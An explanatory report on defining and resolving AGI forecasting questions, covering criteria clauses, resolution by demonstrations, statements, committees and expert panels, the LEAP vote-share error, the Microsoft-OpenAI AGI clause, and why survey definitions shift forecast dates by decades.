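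Manifold's market on drop-in remote workers, meaning AI that can replace someone who works remotely, shows how hard such a system is to define. Its creator told people not to trade until the definition was ready. He treats a long adversarial Turing test as necessary but not sufficient, because a system might pass it and still lose coherence after a couple of hours. One commenter posted a list of requirements drafted by Claude 3.7, including a 90 percent success rate in at least three kinds of office work. Another commenter doubted that anyone would ever run the Turing test.

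### A specimen question

The sample question below has one clause for each criterion and uses published tests where they exist. It resolves yes if a single AI system meets every clause before 1 January 2030. The last column shows the status of each clause in late November 2026.

| Criterion | Clause | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Professionals rate its work at least as good as a human's in 60% of GDPval comparisons | Met |
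| Adaptation | It scores at least 85% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games in either official harness | Met |
| Long autonomous work | It completes 16 of 20 unpublished office jobs that take a skilled newcomer 40 hours each, with at most 15 minutes of permitted help per working day | Unmeasured |
| Value | Human evaluators pass at least 50% of its Remote Labor Index projects, and it costs no more than the freelancers did | Failed |
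| One system | The developer names one product in advance, and it takes every test in one sitting | Unmeasured |

GPT-5.5, which is no longer among the strongest models, met the breadth clause with 84.9 percent, and GPT-6.2 Astra would very probably pass too. GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon all meet the adaptation clause easily. On value, Claude Fable 5 led the July leaderboard with 15.8 percent. Models released since have probably improved on that, but it would be surprising if any had more than tripled it.

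Nobody has tested a system on the 40-hour jobs, so a strict resolver has to write "unmeasured". The best indirect evidence suggests that current systems would fail. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of AI research tasks that take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of those that take four to eight. A system at that level is very unlikely to finish 80 percent of week-long jobs. AI research may be harder than ordinary office work, though.

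OpenAI's figures also show that a system with uneven abilities scores lower when it must succeed at every task than its average suggests. The company's agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 percent of those that involved launching them, and 25 percent of those that involved code for running finished models, an average of 46 percent. If a project needed one task of each type, the agents could finish it at most 25 percent of the time, and only 7 percent if the three results were independent.

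Even with every clause required, the specimen can miss something important that nobody thought to include. None of its clauses tests judgement directly. In METR's November evaluation, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Zvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra as highly intelligent but bad at working out what the user wanted. Every, a company of about 30 people, tried Astra on real work and found that it stopped too soon when building software from start to finish. Nobody there who tried it switched back to it. The long-work and value clauses would catch some of these failures, since a client won't accept work that does the wrong job, however well it's done.

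### Changing one threshold at a time

| Change to the specimen | Old verdict on the clause | New verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth: 60% in each of GDPval's 44 occupations | Met | Unmeasured |
| Adaptation: Standard harness only | Met | Failed |
| Adaptation: Standard harness only, 70% | Met | Met by GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Adaptation: unpublished office software instead of games | Met | Unmeasured |
| Long work: half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks | Unmeasured | Failed |
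| Long work: a third of its four-to-eight-hour tasks | Unmeasured | Met |
| Value: 15% of projects instead of 50% | Failed | Met by Claude Fable 5 |

Several of these pass-or-fail results depend on small margins. GPT-6.2 Astra clears a 70 percent threshold in the Standard harness by 0.3 points. OpenAI's agents miss the two-to-four-hour threshold by 4 points but have gained 23 points since March, so they may well pass it within a couple of months.

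Requiring 60 percent in every occupation makes the clause much stricter, partly because a system can miss the threshold by bad luck. GDPval's public set has about five tasks per occupation, so a system would have to match the professional on at least three of the five in all 44 occupations. Even a system with an 85 percent chance of doing so on each task would miss the minimum in at least one occupation about 69 percent of the time. Setting a minimum for every occupation therefore requires far more tasks in each.

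No single change makes the question resolve "yes", because each leaves another clause failed or unmeasured. Suppose the writer relaxes two clauses, setting the value clause at 15 percent and the long-work clause at a third of the four-to-eight-hour tasks. Each of the four ability clauses is then met by at least one AI system. But the results come from different systems (GPT-5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's in-house agents and Claude Fable 5), so the one-system clause alone prevents a "yes". If she dropped that clause too, the question would resolve "yes" immediately.

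A forecaster should therefore think hardest about the long-work and value clauses. Raising the ARC-AGI-3 threshold from 85 to 95 percent in the Provider Adapter harness would not change whether the three leading models pass, since all three already score above 95 percent.

### Alternatives to "all of them"

A forecasting question can require a system to meet only some of its criteria. If four independent criteria have 80, 70, 60 and 50 percent chances of being met, the chance of meeting all four is 17 percent, while the chance of meeting at least three is 56 percent. If the criteria were as closely linked as possible, those chances would be 50 and 60 percent. The number of criteria required therefore matters more when the criteria are independent.

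The psychologist Gary Marcus proposed such a rule in 2022, when he challenged Elon Musk to a bet on whether AGI would arrive by 2029. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) lists five tasks: follow a film, understand a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and turn mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. An AI had to do at least three of them because, as The Next Web (2022) quotes Marcus, one or two successes wouldn't show the "general" part of AGI.

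With an "any three" rule, one strange or untested clause can't keep the question from resolving, so an AI that never enters a kitchen could still qualify. But a system with a serious weakness could also qualify. Under "any three of four", it could meet the specimen's breadth, adaptation and value clauses without being able to work alone for more than an afternoon.

How strict the rule is depends on the tasks as well as the number required. Marcus and Brundage's bet requires eight of ten tasks, but four of the ten are at the limit of human ability: a Pulitzer-quality book, an Oscar-quality screenplay, a Nobel-quality discovery and the conversion of proofs. A system that did the other six perfectly would still need two of those four. Brundage pays $20,000 if he loses and receives $2,000 if he wins, so he needs about a 91 percent chance of winning to break even. In early 2025, 54 forecasters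 on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* collectively gave him a 17 percent chance. The same page showed a 96 percent chance that AI would achieve more than two of Marcus's earlier tasks before 2030.

A rule that requires very few items from a list will resolve on the easiest ones. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu bet in effect that no more than one event on a list would happen by 2026. The list ranged from benchmark scores to a robot that could reliably empty a dishwasher. Two high benchmark scores could have lost them the bet, even if no robot could do that task. Both had conceded by the end of 2023.

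A weighted score gives partial credit for each criterion. For example, Manifold's *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* counts a system as AGI if it gets more than 95 points on the ten-ability score. Averaging across the specimen's four ability criteria would be riskier, because a system could score 75 out of 100 while scoring zero on long autonomous work. A minimum for each criterion would prevent this, but it would partly restore the requirement that a system meet every criterion.

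She could also ask a separate question about each criterion. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that for some purposes it is more useful to know when AI will reach several lower levels of ability, in what order and how far apart. Separate questions preserve that information, and someone who cares only about office work can ignore the question about the robot.

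Separate questions don't give the probability that one system meets all the criteria, and their answers may be inconsistent. In late October 2026, Metaculus forecasters put weakly general AI in September 2027 and gave a median of 28 months from weak AGI to superintelligence. Adding the two puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before their median for general AI. Medians don't strictly add up, and only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question, against about 1,900 for general AI. The model car test for general AI could also explain part of the discrepancy, since a superintelligence without good robot hands might fail it. A platform that splits AGI into separate questions should therefore add one about a single system meeting all the criteria.

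Metaculus also combines forecasts in what it calls an index. Whoever creates an index picks several questions that bear on a vague topic, gives each a weight, and decides whether a "yes" should raise or lower the index. The result is a weighted average between −100 and 100. In July 2026, Metaculus listed three indexes, on the spread of AI through society (21 questions), readiness for AGI in 2030 (8) and threats to American democracy (40).

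None of the three measures whether AGI has arrived. Metaculus' *AGI Readiness Index* comes closest, but it measures whether the world will be prepared for AGI, assuming it arrives in 2030. Participants at a 2024 workshop each proposed three questions they would put to an oracle just before AGI arrived. They narrowed these to eight, and each participant divided ten points among them. Two questions tied for the most points, one about requiring AI companies to follow safety policies and accept outside audits, and the other about a public list of AI incidents.

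An index of AGI's arrival would be easy to build by averaging forecasts for the separate criteria, but it would not show how likely one system is to meet them all. If a certain "yes" counts as 100 and a certain "no" as −100, forecasts of 80, 70 and 60 percent become 60, 40 and 20, which average 40. The index is 40 whether the chance of one system meeting all three criteria is 10 percent or 60 percent. An index is better for following progress, because it moves whenever any of its forecasts does, while a joint forecast can stay near zero for years if one criterion looks out of reach.

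## Who decides that the criteria are met

Two of the specimen question's five clauses were still unmeasured in late November 2026, and a resolver would have to decide how to treat them. Resolvers differ in how much evidence they need and in what they stand to gain from each answer, so the same system could count as AGI several years earlier under one resolver than under another.

### Demonstrations, statements and committees

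According to the copy of its text on Manifold, Metaculus's general question resolves as soon as someone demonstrates a system that passes all four tests, a system's developers say confidently and credibly that it can pass them, or a committee decides by majority vote. The committee consists of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses in good faith.

A demonstration is the most convincing of the three, but someone would have to stage a two-hour Turing test, run two benchmarks and get a robot to build a model car, all with the same system. A statement takes the developer almost no effort, but it is the easiest to exaggerate because announcing AGI brings a lot of publicity. Administrators also have to judge whether the claim is "credible". A question writer could set a stricter standard for statements by requiring the developer to address each clause separately and publish the evidence.

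A committee can handle cases that the other two routes can't, such as a system that has passed three of the tests and done something clearly harder than the fourth. But each route can only resolve the question as "yes". If the committee votes against a system, the question stays open, and a developer's statement the following month could still resolve it, so the resolution date depends on whichever route is easiest to satisfy.

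The committee clause also conflicts with Metaculus's current guidelines, which tell writers not to give question authors any authority over the resolution. The closest current option is a Resolution Council, a person or group assigned to resolve a question that could be among the most important 1 percent on the site. Metaculus can appoint someone else if a council member isn't available. The committee clause has no such provision, which matters for a question that may stay open for decades.

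Administrators also have to interpret the text. They have said they read the weak question's Loebner clause as requiring an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, because judges in past contests asked the chatbots Winograd schemas. On that reading, the five-minute test that GPT-4.5 passed probably doesn't count.

On Manifold, the person who creates a market normally decides how it resolves. The creator of a market on "weak AGI" by the end of 2025 promised to resolve it as "yes" if they believed that a system qualified and a majority of industry experts agreed. The creator expected a system to qualify but bet on "no", doubting that the experts would recognise it. The bet was reasonable under that rule, but it gave the creator a reason to find that the experts disagreed. One trader complained that the experts would be biased too, and compared them to car salesmen describing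 their own cars.

A market's creator can also disappear. The creator of Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* deleted their account, and someone then asked the traders whether it should copy the result of another market, which depends on a long adversarial Turing test. People who had bet on one definition of AGI could have been paid according to another.

### A majority of experts

Under LEAP's rule, AGI has arrived when more than half of its own panellists agree that a system meets the definition. This has advantages for a definition that covers every non-physical occupation, because no single test could cover them all. The panellists can weigh benchmark results against reports from law firms and hospitals, and no one person's opinion settles the matter.

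The drawback of letting a panel decide is that forecasters must also predict the panel's opinion. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a qualifying system will exist by the end of 2035. If it does, she sees a 75 percent chance that most of the panel will have recognised it by then. If it doesn't, she sees a 5 percent chance that most of them will wrongly think it does. Her forecast that the panel will judge the criteria met by that date should be 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 33 percent.

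For an earlier year in which she thinks the chance of a qualifying system is only 5 percent, the same assumptions give an 8.5 percent chance that the panel will declare the criteria met, and more than half of that comes from the panel declaring it wrongly. A majority rule can therefore raise the forecast for early dates and lower it for later ones.

The panel also has to exist when the vote is held. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, has planned its monthly surveys through 2028. It would have to reassemble the panel or recruit a new one for a vote in the 2040s, and a forecaster today can't know who would be on it.

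### When a vote share became a probability

In reporting on an earlier LEAP question, the institute itself confused what the panel would say with what would happen. It had described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would then choose each one as the best match for the general level of progress. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23 percent. The institute presented this as a 23 percent chance of the rapid scenario.

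Yarrow Bouchard pointed out the problem in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025), a repeatedly updated forum post. Bouchard compares the answers to an election forecast. If a model predicts that Joe Biden will win 55 percent of the vote, his chance of winning the election is different and could easily be 80 or 90 percent. The survey asked only for the equivalent of the vote share, so the respondents' probabilities can't be worked out from their answers.

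The blogger titotal then separated three questions that the institute had run together. One expert could give a different answer to each:

| Question | Her answer |
|---|---|
| Will progress be rapid? | 23% |
| Will "rapid" be the panel's most common choice? | 36% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? | 35%, or 20% under a different scoring rule |

For the second answer, the expert thinks the panel has a 90 percent chance of choosing "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and a 20 percent chance if it isn't. The overall probability that the panel will choose "rapid" is therefore 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36 percent.

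The third answer depends on an assumption about how the panellists would split. Suppose 85 percent of them would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid and 20 percent if it weren't. The institute scored this question by penalising the square of her error, so her best answer is the average of the two shares weighted by their probabilities, which is 35 percent. If it had penalised the absolute error instead, her best answer would be 20 percent, the more likely of the two shares.

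Very few people probably did this in the middle of a long survey. The question took up three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and didn't repeat at the end what respondents were being asked for. titotal thinks many respondents simply gave their own probability of rapid progress, and one superforecaster admitted doing so. The 23 percent might therefore be close to the probability that the institute first reported, but nobody can tell how many people answered which question.

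By 2 December 2025, the institute had corrected both its report and its announcement. Both now say that the average expert expects 23 percent of LEAP panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The researchers still defend the design. They want to score forecasters for accuracy, and people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panellists' votes. They also trust the panel more than any one expert. If an expert will call progress rapid whatever happens, they would rather know what he expects his peers to say. They point out that the report's five main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence, so one faulty question out of 18 has little effect on them.

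The point about scoring is a good reason to add a question about the panel, but not to drop the direct one. titotal recommends asking experts first for their own probability and then what the panel will say. The difference between the two answers would also show how far each expert trusts the panel.

LEAP avoids the vote-share mistake in its AGI question by asking when a majority will agree that AGI has arrived, an event that has an ordinary probability. But the median answer is a forecast of when the panellists will agree, and is easy to misquote as the date when experts expect AGI.

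### The Microsoft and OpenAI panel

The best-known panel for deciding whether AGI has arrived came from a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI. Before October 2025, Microsoft stood to lose its rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. Under the deal Microsoft (2025) announced that month, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 whatever the panel decided.

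OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. Verification would therefore benefit OpenAI at Microsoft's expense, so it made sense to let neither company decide alone. But the panel's job was to check OpenAI's declarations, so it would have had nothing to verify if OpenAI had built a qualifying system and not declared it.

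The panel no longer has a role, and it seems never to have ruled on a claim. On 27 February 2026, the companies still described the AGI definition and process as unchanged, according to a history of the clause by the programmer Willison. Two months later they amended the contract again. OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", and Directions on Microsoft (2026) concludes that the AGI clause is gone. TechYes' *Openai microsoft renegotiate contract* (2026) also reports that there is no longer an independent panel.

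### GPT-6 Astra and the "AGI era"

OpenAI could therefore talk about AGI in September 2026 without contractual consequences. When it launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it said the model saturated ARC-AGI-3. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026). He called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and said that, for him personally, "I do think we're there." Three days later, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived.

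ARC Prize, which had run the test, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, despite the near-perfect score. The two organisations agreed on the score but not on what it showed. AGI Society, an association of AGI researchers, found that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Brockman conceded that AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to Mondaq's *Special Edition*.

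Tech Trenches points out that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional work, though it was the company's closest match to the charter's definition of AGI. Although the omission doesn't show that Astra would have done badly, it illustrates why a resolver shouldn't let the developer choose which results to present.

The five ways of settling a question would have treated Astra differently that month:

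| Route | Would Astra have counted as AGI? |
|---|---|
| Public demonstration | No, because nobody showed it passing all the tests on either Metaculus list |
| Developer's statement | No, because Brockman gave a personal opinion and named no tests |
| Committee | Unknown, because no committee seems to have voted |
| Expert majority | Unknown without a vote |
| Market creator's judgement | Possibly, depending on the creator |

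Looser wording could have led to a "yes". Manifold's question about AGI by 2030 accepts wide recognition by "major labs" as one way to meet its last condition. A trader could argue that remarks by OpenAI's president count towards this, although one executive's personal view is not wide recognition. A clause about recognition should specify whose statements count, how many are needed, and whether the speakers must state their definition.

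### Tests that nobody runs

Manifold's *AGI When?* resolves to the year in which a system exists that could pass a high-quality adversarial Turing test. More than 1,000 people have traded on it. One trader asked when the tests would take place, and another replied that none seemed to be planned. A third mentioned a long-running bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, whose organisers appear committed to holding a test in 2029. Traders have also discussed what would happen if Kurzweil or Kapor conceded. The market's criteria are still a draft and may change.

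One remedy is to count an untested clause as failed once the deadline passes. This rule is easy to apply, but it changes the question to what people will demonstrate, so the question's title should include the word "demonstrated". Otherwise a "no" could mislead anyone who reads only the title.

A smaller fallback test is better if someone will pay for it. For the specimen's long-work clause, if nobody has run all 20 of the 40-hour jobs by a month before the deadline, the question could require five instead, with a pass mark of four. The smaller test gives much weaker evidence, because a system that can do only half of such jobs would have about a 19 percent chance of passing, compared with less than 1 percent on the full test. A system that can do 80 percent of them would pass about 74 percent of the time.

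A third option is to resolve the question to a probability. Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* does this if nobody achieves the feat and no negative result appears in the last quarter of 2025. It then resolves to its creator's estimate of the chance that an existing system could have done it, given four months of one engineer's time. If that estimate is 70 percent, a "yes" share pays 70 percent of its full value.

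This is more honest than forcing a yes or no, and the creator promised not to trade. But traders are forecasting one person's opinion, so the median estimate of several named experts would be better. Metaculus can't use this method for yes-or-no questions, because its only outcomes are yes, no, ambiguous and annulled.

### Prizes and benchmarks that disappear

Metaculus opened the question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* on 24 September 2021, two years after the last contest, and resolved it as ambiguous on 27 October. The likely reason is that the contest had ended, so the medal could no longer be won. Five people had forecast before the question was resolved, and their median date was July 2031.

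The weak AGI question refers to the same prize but is still open, because a similar test by another organiser would count. A question that depends on a benchmark can be protected in a similar way. Its criteria should specify the version, which successor counts, and who may run the test if the original publisher stops. If a source disappears, Metaculus administrators try to find a functional equivalent unless the question's terms forbid it, but they may not find one for a benchmark that measures something unusual.

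When a question has no fair answer, Metaculus resolves it as ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, or annuls it if the facts are clear but the question's wording or assumptions failed. Nobody receives a score in either case.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 8 percent of Metaculus questions have historically been annulled. The researchers had AI agents write 1,499 questions and asked an expert forecaster to check 100 of them. The forecaster judged that three should be annulled, which puts the true rate at about 4 percent, with a range from 1 to 8. All three failed for lack of data, one because a US government shutdown had stopped its source and two because their sources had never published the figures needed.

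For AGI questions, 8 percent is probably too low. The AI-written questions had to resolve within about three months, while an AGI question can run for decades, and Metaculus warns that questions about the more distant future are harder to write. Prieto (2023) reports that of 111 AI questions Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019, 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Some of the questions had time horizons of more than six years, so the other 42 had not necessarily failed.

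Platforms may also come to rely on AI resolvers, which seem to rarely annul questions. Three copies of Gemini 3 Pro resolved all 1,499 questions and would have annulled none of them. With another model added to break ties, the system identified only one of the three questions that the human expert would have annulled. Bosse and colleagues found that Gemini tended to accept snippets from search results without checking whether the question allowed the source. An AI resolver could therefore give a confident but unwarranted answer to an AGI question whose benchmark no longer exists.

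Annulment can also distort the forecast. A forecaster who wants a good score should give the probability of "yes" assuming that the question isn't annulled. Suppose she thinks AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2030. Fast progress makes benchmarks obsolete, so she puts the chance of annulment at 20 percent if AGI arrives and 5 percent if it doesn't. Her forecast should then be 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.475), or about 46 percent. The difference is small here, but it would be larger if the question depended on a benchmark that its publisher was likely to retire.

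### Separate dates for building, announcing and ruling

A company can have a system for some time before anyone outside knows about it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The model wasn't for sale, so a definition like LEAP's, which requires a commercially available system, would have excluded it.

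*50 years after the first AGI becomes publicly known*, a Metaculus question by the user uganda, asks how many hours passed between the first AGI coming online and the public learning of it, as judged by historians 50 years later. In October 2024, the median of 60 forecasters was 1,207 hours, or about 50 days. The middle half of the probability ran from 9 days to about 7 months, and 17 percent was on more than 10,000 hours, or about 14 months. These forecasts are guesses, and they predate the safety delays of 2026, which could make such gaps longer.

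A question writer can assign separate dates to a system's completion, its first public description and the ruling that it meets the criteria. Suppose a company finishes a qualifying system in March 2029, describes it publicly in June, and a panel rules in November that it meets the criteria. Metaculus's general question would resolve as June, the date of the first public description. A question that requires experts to agree would resolve as November. A third question could use the March completion date, but only the company's records would settle it, and the company might have reasons to choose a flattering date.

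The panel should therefore date its ruling and name the version of the system it assessed. A ruling such as "As of 1 January 2030, no publicly described system met clauses 3 and 4" can be corrected later if records show that a private system met them by that date. The question should also specify whether such a correction changes the result. Metaculus sometimes re-resolves questions when it discovers an error, but an unpublished system wouldn't make the original ruling an error if the question covered only publicly known systems.

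## How much the definition changes the forecast

Changing the definition of AGI can apparently move a forecast by decades, while using the date a system is completed instead of the date it is ruled to qualify might move it by months. Comparing published forecasts rarely shows how much of the difference comes from the definition, because different people made them in different years. The best evidence is from surveys that put two definitions to similar people at the same time.

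### Every task or every occupation

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. The October 2023 survey had 2,778 participants, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results in 2025 in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some participants about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked others about full automation of labour (FAOL), which arrives when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. They told both groups to ignore work where being human is an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

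The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2047 (1,714 answers) and of FAOL by 2116 (774 answers). The survey assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have had similar views about AI on average. The 69-year gap therefore comes almost entirely from the difference between the questions.

This result is strange because the two events are nearly the same. An accountant's job consists of tasks such as checking invoices and explaining a tax bill to a client. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every job. HLMI also covers tasks that nobody does for a living, so FAOL should arrive at about the same time or slightly earlier. Decisions, such as a surgeon's choice of whether to operate, are tasks too, and even if a job were more than its tasks, the difference could hardly justify a delay of seven decades.

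Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they point out two differences in how the questions were introduced. Only the HLMI question told participants to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the FAOL question, participants forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated.

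The second difference seems more important. Someone who has just spent a minute thinking of the hardest job to automate will have its difficulties in mind, while someone who reads "every task" may picture a typical task. The assumption about disruption probably has a much smaller effect. If a researcher sees a 10 percent chance of a disaster that permanently stops AI research, her overall chance of HLMI reaches 50 percent when her forecast assuming no disaster reaches 56 percent (50 out of 90). For most people, that would be a few years after the no-disaster forecast reaches 50 percent.

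The survey also asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. Extrapolating from their answers gives a median of 19 more years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL. This suggests that the FAOL forecast is the outlier, but the method is rough. It ignores any acceleration, and matching people in one area is easier than matching them in all areas.

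| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates in the last row are from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Portfolio gives 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 survey, while Grace and colleagues give 2060, so its other dates could also be off by a year. The gap has narrowed since 2022, but it has appeared in all four surveys, so one unusual sample can't explain it.

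### Asking for a year or for a probability

The way a question asks for a forecast matters, as well as the wording of the event. For each event, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked half the participants for the years by which they would give it a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of happening. It asked the other half for the chance that the event would happen within certain numbers of years, which were 10, 20 and 40 for HLMI.

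People who named years put the 50 percent date for HLMI 17 years away, in about 2040, while those who named probabilities put it 34 years away, in about 2057. Both groups used the same definition, and the published date of 2047 is a compromise between their answers. The same pattern appeared in 2016 and 2022.

Turning the answers into a single date also requires judgement in two steps, which Adamczewski (2024) separates in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* The analyst has to decide how to fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers and how to combine everyone's curves.

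The fitted curve often supplies a date that the respondent never gave. Suppose a researcher gives FAOL a 10 percent chance within 10 years, 20 percent within 20 and 40 percent within 50. A curve with a constant chance of about 1 percent a year fits all three answers well, and it reaches 50 percent after about 66 years. If she answered in 2023, that date is 2089, but the questions went no further than 2073. AI Impacts fits gamma curves, a family that includes this one, and every gamma curve eventually reaches 100 percent. The method therefore cannot represent the view that machines may never do all human work.

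AI Impacts then averages the curves, which can give a later date than the typical researcher would. If five researchers put the chance of FAOL by 2080 at 90, 60, 50, 10 and 5 percent, the median researcher reaches 50 percent in 2080. The average is only 43 percent, so the combined forecast reaches 50 percent later.

### Current forecasts and their definitions

The table below sets the AI Impacts dates beside those from Metaculus and LEAP.

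| Event | Who forecast it, and when | 50% date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI: four tests, including an Atari game | Metaculus users, October 2026 | September 2027 | None |
| General AI: four tests, including a model car | Metaculus users, October 2026 | November 2030 | None |
| HLMI: every task | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2042 | No major disruption to science |
| AGI: better than the 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation | LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | 2047 | Most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists |
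| The same | LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | 2050 | The same |
| FAOL: every occupation | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2098 | None stated |

The definition alone can't be credited with the whole range of dates, from 2027 to 2098, because the rows also differ in who answered, when they answered and what they were told to assume. The LEAP superforecasters' date of 2047 happens to match the HLMI date from the 2023 survey, although the two forecasts have almost nothing else in common. LEAP's definition excludes physical work and requires a panel's agreement, while HLMI includes plumbing and surgery and requires only that such machines be feasible.

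A consistent forecaster should expect a narrower capability no later than a broader one that includes it. For example, the AI Futures Project's automated coder, which a leading AI company would keep in preference to its human programmers, has to master only one kind of work. A forecaster should therefore date it no later than a system that does all office work. This order need not hold between forecasters, since an optimist's date for full automation can easily be earlier than a sceptic's date for automated coding.

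### Removing LEAP's condition

LEAP's dates look earlier than they would without their condition, which is that most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Forecasting Research reports that the median expert gave this an 80 percent chance. The date of 2050 is the median if it happens, so an expert with exactly these views gives AGI a 40 percent chance (0.8 × 0.5) of being recognised by 2050.

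Her overall chance reaches 50 percent when her conditional forecast reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5 percent. The experts' conditional forecast reaches 50 percent in 2050 and 75 percent in 2065. A straight line between those points gives:

$$2050 + \frac{62.5 - 50}{75 - 50} \times 15 \approx 2057$$

The unconditional median is therefore about 2057, seven years later than the headline date. By the same calculation, her 25 percent date is about 2042 instead of 2039.

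These dates are only approximate, and the straight line is the smaller problem. The 80 percent and the 2050 are medians of two separate sets of answers, and perhaps no expert gave both. Suppose a panel has three members:

| Expert | Chance that AGI is recognised before 2100 | Median if it is | Unconditional median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 2040 | Shortly after 2040 |
| B | 80% | 2070 | After 2070 |
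| C | 50% | 2050 | About 2100 |

The panel's medians are 80 percent and 2050, the same as in LEAP. But the median of the three unconditional dates is B's, which is later than 2070. The Forecasting Research Institute could avoid this problem by calculating each panellist's unconditional date and then taking the median.

### Changing one thing at a time

Some pairs of forecasts differ in only one main respect, so they show roughly how much each choice matters.

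| What changes | What stays the same | Dates | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Every occupation" instead of "every task" | AI Impacts survey, 2023 | 2047 and 2116 | 69 years |
| Asking for probabilities instead of years | HLMI question, 2023 | 2040 and 2057 | 17 years |
| Asking in 2022 instead of 2023 | HLMI question | 2047 and 2060 | 13 years |
| Dropping the condition | LEAP experts' answers | 2050 and about 2057 | 7 years |
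| Asking experts instead of superforecasters | LEAP question, 2026 | 2047 and 2050 | 3 years |
| The "general" list of tests instead of the "weak" one | Metaculus, October 2026 | 2027 and 2030 | 3 years |

Changing the definition produces both the largest gap in the table, between HLMI and FAOL, and one of the smallest, between the two Metaculus lists. The Metaculus lists are just over three years apart, even though they differ far more than HLMI and FAOL do, since only one of them requires a robot to build a car. One reason may be that Metaculus users can see both questions and keep their answers consistent, while nobody in the AI Impacts survey saw both HLMI and FAOL.

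Metaculus users also expect fast progress, which makes their forecast dates for the milestones closer together. If one definition requires a system to handle tasks 32 times as long as another does (five doublings), the two dates will be 20 months apart for someone who expects task length to double every four months, but ten years apart for someone who expects it to double every two years. A stricter definition therefore delays the forecast more for people who expect slower progress.

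The choice of respondents can still matter, even though LEAP's experts and superforecasters differed little. Grace and colleagues found that researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than those at frontier companies. According to Portfolio, the 2024 survey probably underrepresents researchers at these companies, because AI Impacts finds participants through publications and the companies now publish less. If those researchers do expect faster progress, the survey's dates are later than those the field as a whole would give.

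People also disagree when the definition is very clear. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey that asked experts whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems chosen in 2000, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave it an 81 percent chance and another quarter only 30 percent. The question leaves little room for interpretation, so most of that gap must come from different beliefs about AI.

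Past accuracy doesn't yet show which forecasters have better beliefs about when HLMI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. Those who expected it later predicted the year's results slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Predicting benchmark scores a year ahead is also a weak test of a forecast about the 2040s.

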